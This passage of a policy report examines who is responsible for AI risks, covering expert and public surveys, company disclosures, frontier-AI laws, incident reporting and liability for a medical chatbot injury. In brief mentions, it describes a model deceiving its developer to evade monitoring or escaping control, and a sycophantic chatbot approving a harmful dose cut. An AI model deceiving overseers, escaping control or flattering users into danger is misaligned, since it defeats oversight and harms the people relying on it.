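The result looks better if developers and governance actors have different jobs. One expert, writing about fraud, called governance actors only "minimally responsible" and compared them to judges, who aren't responsible for crime. On this view, a regulator's task is to make somebody else deal with the risk. Responsibility would then be usefully shared, with the developer making the model safe and the government checking that it has. But other experts gave governments work of their own. One argued that only governments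 could efficiently defuse the race between developers, particularly across borders.

The ratings don't show how to divide the work, because the experts were asked who should address each risk but not what each party should do. Suppose a new model might help someone make a dangerous virus. Someone has to design a test for that, run it, decide which results are too dangerous, and stop the release if necessary. If developers and governments both score 5, we still don't know which of them should do each job. The experts ranked the parties fairly clearly, but developers and governments could each accept their score and still expect the other to act first.

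The panel was also lopsided, so most of the experts were assigning work to other people. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, nine worked for a frontier AI company and twelve for a government. More than two thirds worked at universities or other research organisations.

### Do companies accept the part that experts give them?

Outsiders can rarely see how a company manages AI risks, so the follow-up study looked at whether companies even mention them. Saeri and colleagues selected the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025, and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for 165 terms about AI and its dangers.

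A language model, GPT-5.2, labelled each matching passage with any of the 24 risks that the company recognised as real or relevant. A risk counted even if the company didn't describe a response to it, but a general remark about privacy counted only if it concerned AI. When researchers independently coded a sample of 500 passages, the model's labels matched theirs at least as well as their labels matched one another's. A person then reviewed the evidence for each company and risk. The team also emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

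Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none, give or take about eight points. More of the top 100 mentioned discrimination (41) than any other risk. The table shows how the top 100 treated the five risks that the experts considered most severe.

| Risk | Experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
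|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 21.5% | 4% |
| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 21.0% | 35% |
| Concentration of power among those who control AI | 18.0% | 0% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to cut corners | 16.6% | 0% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 16% |

Companies were more likely to mention a risk if their own sector was vulnerable to it. Among the top 100 companies, each extra point of vulnerability on the experts' five-point scale was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the likelihood of mentioning the risk. Even so, companies in the most vulnerable sectors did not mention 77 percent of these risks.

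A company's responsibility for a risk made no visible difference to whether it mentioned that risk. Deployers had their highest responsibility score, 4.7, for problems that can arise when many AI systems interact, but only one of the 96 deployers in the top 100 mentioned them. Chip and cloud suppliers had their lowest score for discrimination, but nearly half mentioned it. Companies seem more willing to write about dangers to themselves than about dangers they are supposed to prevent, as the moral hazard argument would predict.

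The 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100 acknowledged more risks than other companies, with an average of eight each. Eleven of them (85 percent) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15 percent) acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals of the people who built or use them.

Those figures leave out three of the most important developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not publicly traded when the team drew its sample. OpenAI and Anthropic write about misalignment a good deal, but even counting all three as acknowledging it would raise the share only to five of 16, or 31 percent. A more serious problem is that the team excluded model cards, in which developers describe the tests they ran on a particular model. A company that discusses misalignment only in its model cards would be counted as not acknowledging it.

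A company may also manage a risk it never mentions, or mention one and do nothing about it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some kind of precaution and 68 named a risk, but they seldom explained which risk a precaution was for. A bank that says nothing about misalignment may consider it the developer's problem, doubt that it exists, or see no benefit in alarming its shareholders. Saeri and colleagues concede that a company gains little by being frank while its competitors aren't.

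One proposal is to give each company a list of risks to report on. Every large company would cover a few common risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI. Financial firms would add fraud, and companies that deploy AI would add the dangers of AI systems interacting. Companies would also state which precaution addresses which risk. This would not force them to act, but a company that omitted a listed risk could no longer claim it had not been asked to report on it.

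### What laypeople answer

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans online in August 2025. Each participant first read about one of 24 everyday situations involving a fictional chatbot. In one, a user asks for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and some participants also read that the recipe contained nuts. At the end, participants wrote in their own words who should address the potential harms of generative AI, and the researchers sorted the answers by the parties they named.

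| Party | Experts' usual rating out of 5 | Share of laypeople who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | 4 to 5 | 48.9% |
| AI companies (for the experts, general-purpose developers) | 4 to 5 | 46.7% |
| Users | 3 at most | 11.6% |
| The general public (for the experts, people affected by AI) | 2 to 3 | 7.1% |

Experts and the public rank who should manage AI risks in the same order, and neither group clearly prefers governments or companies. Almost 30 percent of the public respondents explicitly said that managing the risks requires a joint effort.

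Their answers were more useful than the experts' scores in one respect, because many said who should do what. They said companies should fix the tools, since "They built it", governments should make sure that companies do, and users should check what a chatbot tells them. Some participants wanted governments to require safeguards or to pay for retraining people who lose their jobs. Few people mentioned auditors or researchers. One liked the idea of a council of scientists and programmers but expected the industry to "run right over consumers" anyway.

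People could name several parties, so the shares overlap, and someone who didn't mention users may still believe that they have duties. Most of the situations cast the participants as innocent users, so they may have been less likely to think of misuse. They were also unusually familiar with AI. About 85 percent had used ChatGPT, against 34 percent of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey, and Li and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents the country. They also cite an earlier American survey in which people gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility than corporations. The high ranking of governments therefore looks more reliable than that of companies. Holding either of them responsible doesn't necessarily mean that the public trusts them to do the job.

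### The case for users and deployers

Some of the experts thought the panel had assigned too little responsibility to users. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law held the manufacturer more responsible than the attacker, manufacturers would make only blunt knives and attackers would switch to clubs. In this view, developers can't make a general-purpose tool harmless without making it useless, so at some point responsibility has to pass to the user. Another expert pointed out that most toxic content comes from people who seek it out by prompting a chatbot repeatedly until it produces some.

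The argument for deployers is stronger, because they control more. One expert with experience on the deployer's side said that, in the case of privacy, the deployer chooses the model, decides which customer data to send to it and how long to keep the records, and makes the promises to customers. The developer may know nothing about any of this. A deployer can also switch off a safeguard that the developer built, or never switch it on. On jobs, one expert argued that nobody blames solar panel makers for unemployment among coal miners, and that a call centre that replaces its staff with a chatbot should be responsible for the lost jobs.

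People from industry, government and universities had a similar argument at a meeting held by AI Singapore, a national research programme. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* records several comparisons they made. If a model is like a raw material, much the same whoever supplies it, the developer should be responsible only for its general quality. If it is more like a component, with design choices and flaws that only the developer knows about, the developer should be responsible for more. Some participants compared developers to universities, which aren't responsible for what their graduates do, although a model can't take responsibility for its actions as a graduate can.

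Deployers increasingly adapt models with their own data, which shifts some of the responsibility to them. The participants thought that users should also accept some responsibility, at least for what they type in. But they also noticed that people feel detached from how an AI system works, and so trust it too much and feel less responsible for the result.

Most of the experts replied that users and the public lack the means to act. One wrote that users have learned to skip the terms and conditions, and often have to accept them to get the service. Another warned that giving responsibility to affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". A person refused a loan by a bank's software didn't choose the software and may not know it exists. Li and colleagues make a similar point about "responsibility without power". Their participants often knew that chatbots make things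 up, which users can sometimes check, but seldom mentioned how companies collect their data, which users can't check.

Separating misuse from honest mistakes resolves much of this disagreement. The knife comparison fits someone who uses AI to commit fraud, but not a patient who asks a chatbot about her medicine in good faith, because she can't tell whether the chatbot is reliable. It also overlooks that many developers run their models as a service, so unlike knife makers, they can watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

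Deployers' ability to manage AI risks depends largely on their size and the information they have. Norhashim notes that deployers need details about a model that only its developer has, and that with few developers to choose from, they may have to accept the contract they are offered or go without. Banks are in a better position, and their direct liability for failures and biases in the AI systems they use has prompted them to negotiate specific terms with developers.

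## What must developers and governments do before harm occurs?

Legislators have begun to divide up the work that Saeri and colleagues' experts assigned to both developers and governments. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models. The US Congress has passed no equivalent, and the federal government has relied on a voluntary arrangement and on existing powers meant for other purposes.

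California's law, reprinted in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, both take effect on January 1, 2027, but the Illinois act's duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The three laws have the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions.

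They cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control. A gang that directs a model step by step to break into banks seems to fall outside this definition. The definition also seems to exclude the epilepsy patient's seizure in the chatbot example, as well as misinformation and concentration of power, two of the five risks that the experts considered most severe.

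The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, covers much more, with rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and separate rules for general-purpose models. It distinguishes a provider, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market, from a deployer. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

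The table shows who may do each of six tasks, who must do it, and who can act against a party that fails to do it. An entry of "Nobody" marks a governance gap.

| Task | Who may do it | Who must do it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's dangers | Anyone with access to the model | Large developers, under frameworks they write themselves (California now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028); providers of the most capable models (EU) | State attorneys general; the European Commission |
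| Test it independently | Evaluators whom the developer invites; US agencies, if the developer agrees; the European Commission | Nobody | The European Commission, for its own evaluations |
| Block or withdraw it | The developer; the European Commission; the US Commerce Department, through export controls | Nobody, unless the developer's own framework requires it | The European Commission; the Commerce Department |
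| Report an incident | Any member of the public, in the three states | Developers of frontier models (three states); providers of the most capable models (EU) | State attorneys general, against large developers; the European Commission |
| Investigate an incident | State offices, using what they receive; the European Commission | Nobody, beyond reviewing the reports | The European Commission, which can demand documents |
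| Set the pace of development | Each developer, for itself | Nobody | Nobody |

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If it doesn't follow the framework, or misleads the public about whether it does, California's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

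This turns a promise into a legal duty and makes the developer accountable, in Bovens's sense, to an official who can take it to court. But the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, because the law sets no limit on what a released model may be able to do. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York requires a more detailed framework than California does, but also leaves the content to the company.

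The legislators had reasons for this approach. The major developers already had frameworks, and the only shortcoming noted in SB 53's findings is that some of them reported too little. A danger limit written into a statute could also become outdated within a year or two. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend annual updates even to the definition of a frontier model.

The penalties are harder to defend. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it, and New York and Illinois cap fines for repeat violations at $3 million. Fines of a few million dollars probably wouldn't change the outcome of the racing game for a company deciding whether to release its main product. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with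 $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

California and Illinois also rely on employees to report dangers. If employees who handle the risk of serious incidents tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. These employees have the inside knowledge that Thompson wanted an overseer to have, but they have little of the independence he wanted.

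### What the Illinois auditors will check

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States. California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, even if it uses them very little.

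The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. A developer that withheld its worst test results from an Illinois auditor, as the software firm did in the chatbot example, would break the law.

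However, the audit concerns compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to test whether the model can help someone make a virus. The auditor reports whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require, and whether senior staff have real authority over safety. If the framework allows a dangerous level of ability, the developer could pass every audit and still release a dangerous model.

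The state will also see less than the auditor, because the developer blacks out its secrets in the version of the report it sends the state. The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because few accountants understand AI safety and many AI safety researchers lack auditing experience or enough independence from the industry.

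The European Commission is the only official body in the table with its own power to examine a model. It can request documents from a provider under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, and it can evaluate the provider's model. The EU's code of practice asks companies to bring in outside evaluators for their riskiest models, but signing it is voluntary.

### The power to stop a model

No state can block a model for being dangerous. New York came close in 2025, when its senate passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, has no such ban and is closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate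 without registering, but registration involves names, addresses, owners and a fee, and doesn't depend on whether a developer's models are safe.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, though national authorities can ask it to step in, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. This makes it clear whom to blame if nothing happens. But no level of danger obliges the Commission to act, and providers don't need its approval before a release.

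In the United States, a federal department with no AI safety law to enforce stopped two models in June 2026. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president would have needed authority from Congress to impose one, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried without it.

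On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). One was Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the move a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models returned on July 1.

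Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. It said it did not think this should become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk consultancy RANE. RANE warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

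Commentators who otherwise disagree about regulation described the result in similar terms. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, describes the supposedly voluntary testing programme as an involuntary approval system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, on the left, calls the programme "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

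Accounts differ on why the government intervened. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the withdrawal to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the motive may have been a grudge, because Anthropic had insisted on safeguards for military uses of its models and had been feuding with the administration for almost a year. Transformer also notes that Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected to the way it did so in this case.

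The episode showed that the US government can take a model off the market within days, but no public rule specifies when it must. A developer cannot tell what would get its next model withdrawn, and may take the government's silence as approval. Citizens cannot tell whether the government found a model safe or never examined it. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this pattern of interventions in individual companies a "shadow AI policy".

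### Who looks into an incident

A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident leaves out some alarming events. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign spy agency copied a frontier model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer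 is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

Every developer of a frontier model must report incidents, but the three acts provide fines only for large developers that fail to do so. A start-up with little revenue but billions of dollars from investors could train a model above the threshold and illegally hide an accident without facing these fines.

After receiving a report, the state office must review it and may pass it to other agencies. None of the three acts requires anyone to find out what caused the incident. They also don't give the offices new powers to inspect a company's computers, question its engineers or seize its records, although an attorney general who suspects a violation can sue. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services could fill part of this gap because it can write further rules, and the act mentions information about an incident's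 aftermath as something the office might require.

One serious accident could therefore be reported to three states and the European Commission, and each could expect another to investigate. This is a volunteer's dilemma among government agencies. The Commission is the best equipped to investigate, but it is an ocean away from most of the companies. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an AI law research institute, wants mandatory reporting, along with "the ability to investigate serious incidents" and more insight into how companies use AI internally.

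The public will learn little from these reports. The three states exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting with California in 2027. The secrecy encourages companies to be candid and protects details that attackers could use, but customers won't know which developer had the accident. New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. That clause does not create a new defence, but it is unusual in a safety law.

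### How the EU divides the work

The EU gives providers and deployers different duties. For a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider must manage its risks, test it and document how it works. The employer that uses it must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, and tell the provider about serious problems.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, divides responsibility precisely between providers and deployers in its new ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable precautions that allow for people trying to get around them. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such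 images. If an advertising agency makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected image generator, the generator's provider has broken the ban but the agency has not.

Even if AI is like a knife, as one expert suggested, the manufacturer is still responsible for foreseeable misuse that it could reasonably have prevented. Whoever misuses the tool is also responsible, and neither party's fault excuses the other.

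The EU has delayed other parts of its division of labour. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components of products such as medical devices. The reasons given in the amendment are delays in the technical standards that companies need to show they comply, and in national governments' arrangements for supervising them.

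In this documented case, a duty the EU had assigned to providers failed to take effect because their compliance depended on a standards body that was behind schedule and on authorities that some countries had not set up. Neither delay was the providers' fault, and enforcing the rules on time would have punished companies for not meeting standards that did not exist. But a job applicant whom faulty software rejects in early 2027 will have less protection than the EU had planned.

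The amendment also weakened the duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, with help from the Commission and national governments, which now share the duty. The new duty may be easier to check, because it is easier to prove that a company ran a training course than that its staff understood the system.

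In other respects the EU strengthened its supervision. The AI Office, the Commission's department for general-purpose models, will also supervise some of the products that providers build on their own models, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. This puts a model and its chatbot under the same supervisor, which makes it less likely that a flaw goes unaddressed because each of two offices leaves it to the other.

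### Governments that wait for other governments

American politicians often say that regulating AI is someone else's responsibility. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to do so, the Daily Herald reported. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

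But both governors disapproved of the federal government's inaction and signed anyway, so they behaved more like volunteers than bystanders. A law in one big state can also protect people elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since the developers operate in those states and everywhere else. The other 47 states can therefore benefit without doing anything, which is sensible if the three laws are good enough but otherwise leaves people believing they are better protected than they are.

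Federal resistance makes volunteering riskier. National Law Review noted that Hochul first signed the RAISE Act days after Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and all three states let their officials accept an equivalent federal rule in place of their own reporting requirements. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits. These clauses make it easier for the federal government to take over, and they keep companies from having to report the same accident twice under different rules. They may also encourage states to put off improving their laws because a federal law might replace them.

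State regulation is not enough on its own. The states' definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. That leaves military uses of AI largely to the department that buys it. States also have no say over exports and little access to the classified information that would help them judge whether a model could assist a weapons programme.

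Responsibility is divided even more loosely across borders. In the June withdrawal, foreign customers lost access to a model for almost three weeks because of a decision by a government they had not elected. The European Commission can have a model removed from the European market, but it can't stop the same model being sold in Brazil or Japan. Only the developer can withdraw a model everywhere, and even it can't take back weights it has published.

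The last row of the table, the pace of development, is nearly empty at every level of government. State and EU lawmakers have taken the speed of AI development as given and asked companies to manage its consequences. A government that wanted to slow development would need other governments to agree, and a developer would need its rivals to agree, so each can reasonably say the other is responsible.

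### How well companies kept their promises

AI companies have promised to do many of the tasks that nobody is required to do. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing models before release with outside help, protecting model weights, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

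In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that made these commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure only public evidence, so they don't prove that 11 companies had poor security. Companies have good reasons not to reveal their defences to thieves. But outsiders can't tell whether a company quietly kept this promise or forgot about it, and nobody had the authority to ask. The commitments also didn't set a date or name a person for each task, and any investment in security would fulfil the promise to invest in it.

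The frameworks that companies now have to publish have also scored poorly. In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practice from each of the 12 would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies had not stated how much risk they would accept or which abilities would make them pause development.

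The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave its highest overall grade in December 2025, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it might be expected to mark harshly. SaferAI, which also rates AI companies, takes its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where risks are much better understood, so the young AI industry was bound to score badly.

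Low marks matter more now than in 2023 because California requires developers to follow their frameworks, and developers have no legal duty to do what their frameworks leave out. A developer that has never said which model abilities would make it pause cannot be in breach for continuing development.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor does not match them. OpenAI announced such a clause in April 2025 with the latest version of its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous AI abilities. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards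 more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision by 2024. If a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its models would then add little risk. If it did, it would also have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework noted that its measures would protect society only if other organisations adopted similar ones, and that the company's own adoption might depend on whether they did.

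In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

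The developers' argument about extra risk is reasonable for some dangers. If a rival's chatbot will already explain how to make a nerve agent, refusing to explain it may do little more than send the questioner to the rival. The argument is weaker if the developer's own model is better at the task or easier to get. It is very weak for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each such model adds another chance of an accident, however badly guarded the rival's model is.

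Thompson's objection to blaming a rival also applies here, but the developers could answer that they are announcing a policy in advance rather than making an excuse afterward. A warning that they will match a rival might make the rival more careful. In an assurance game, a conditional promise can help both sides if each believes the other will match restraint as well as recklessness.

These clauses let a developer lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones, but don't oblige it to raise them if a rival's are stronger. Suppose that three developers have such clauses and a fourth, which has made no safety promises, releases a dangerous model with few precautions. The first developer relaxes its safeguards and says why. The second can then cite two competitors, and the third can cite three. All three have kept their promises, but their safeguards have moved towards those of the fourth. OpenAI's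 condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's would slow this down, but wouldn't stop it.

California's law requires a developer to follow its own framework. If a clause in that framework lets the developer lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release, and the developer meets the clause's conditions, it has complied. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to show that the developer had misjudged its rival or skipped a step. A release in Beijing or Paris that California cannot regulate can therefore reduce the legal duty of a company in San Francisco.

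The developer also decides whether the condition has been met. It has to judge how well a competitor's safeguards work, usually from the outside, and it stands to gain a great deal of money by interpreting its own obligations leniently. A neutral body could decide instead, but none of the three state laws creates one.

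## Who answers when an AI system causes harm?

Laws on frontier models mostly concern catastrophes. When an AI system injures one person, courts usually apply older rules about negligence, defective products and contracts. These rules let a victim sue several companies at once, but also give each company ways to pass the loss to another.

### One injury and four parties

In the chatbot example, a developer trained the model, a software firm turned it into a medical assistant, and a chain of clinics offered it to patients. A patient with epilepsy had a seizure after the chatbot approved of halving her dose.

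The clinics are the obvious party to sue. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that they owed her a duty of care, that they did less than a reasonable clinic would have done, and that this caused her seizure. Clinics clearly owe their patients care, so the dispute would be about the other two points, such as whether anyone at the clinics tried the chatbot on dosage questions before offering it, and whether she would have cut her dose anyway.

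The clinics might point to a notice on the screen that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice. Such notices are common. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, discuss the line OpenAI displays in ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They argue that it moves the burden of checking onto users, while the chatbot's confident tone discourages them from checking. They accept that some users, such as lawyers who cite cases in court, have a duty to check.

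A notice may count as a warning, but it offers little protection against a claim for physical injury. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient had given up his right to sue for negligence. British law also forbids a business to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

The software firm is in a worse position than the clinics because its managers had seen similar answers in tests and launched anyway. The patient could also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. In most American states, some of these claims don't require proof of carelessness, but she would have to prove a defect, such as an unreasonably dangerous design or an inadequate warning.

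Courts developed product liability rules for physical goods, and it isn't settled whether they cover a chatbot. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service" rather than a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A court that agreed could dismiss the product claims. By contrast, a 2024 EU directive counts software as a product and gives member states until December 9, 2026, to write this into national law.

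The developer is furthest from the patient and has a reasonable defence, since it warned its customers against medical use. But the patient never saw that warning. Her lawyers would argue that the developer could foresee medical questions and had trained the model to be too agreeable. The plaintiffs now suing OpenAI similarly complain about what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design".

The patient may have to bear part of the loss. In many places a court can reduce her damages if it finds that she was careless too, for example by not calling her doctor.

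Contracts then determine how the parties share the loss. Suppose a court orders the clinics to pay $2 million. The software firm's indemnity, a promise to cover the clinics' losses from faulty answers, is capped at one year's fees, or $200,000. The firm's contract with the developer excludes the developer's liability for medical use. The clinics therefore lose $1.8 million, the software firm $200,000 and the developer nothing, although the clinics knew the least about the fault.

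These contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so the patient can still sue the firm or the developer directly. Indemnities can also shift a loss from the customer to the AI supplier. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI assistants produce. A chain of clinics would need a similar promise covering medical advice, and a small customer is unlikely to get one.

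### What each company can see

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue that the outcome of such a chain comes from several companies working together through flows of data, so examining any one of them gives an incomplete account. Each company can see only a short way along the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". For example, a clinic that uses an AI tool to answer patients' questions knows the firm that supplies the software, but may not know which model the software uses or that the model's developer updated it last month. The developer handles a huge number of questions without knowing which come from patients.

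Outsiders see even less of the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations supply which. A patient might therefore sue the clinic because it is the only name she knows.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why a warning may never reach the business at the end of the chain. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. Sometimes the risk arises only when a customer uses two companies' components together. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By that standard the software firm would owe the most for the patient's seizure, because it knew about the bad answers and could have delayed the launch, but the contracts in the example would leave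 it with a tenth of the loss.

### Gaps and crumple zones

Some philosophers think there can be nobody to blame for harm caused by AI, even when everyone has the full facts. Andreas Matthias argued this in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. But a machine that keeps learning can change the rules it follows, so its maker may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame someone without enough control, so society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

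In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame for a harm, or nobody who can explain to the victim why it happened. Officials who rely on a system may be unable to justify its decisions to the public. The fourth gap arises before any harm, when the people who build and use a system don't recognise or act on their duty to prevent it. This gap resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané studied. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that organisations and laws, as well as learning machines, can produce these gaps.

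Someone often does get the blame when an automated system causes harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator with little control over such a system can absorb the blame and protect its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on errors by the operators and pilots.

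The crash that Ryan and colleagues use to test their method fits the description fairly well. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software hadn't recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

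Vasquez bore some responsibility, since watching the road was her job. But engineers and managers had decided how much would depend on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving. The technology didn't prevent investigators from tracing their part in the crash, and prosecutors then decided whom to charge.

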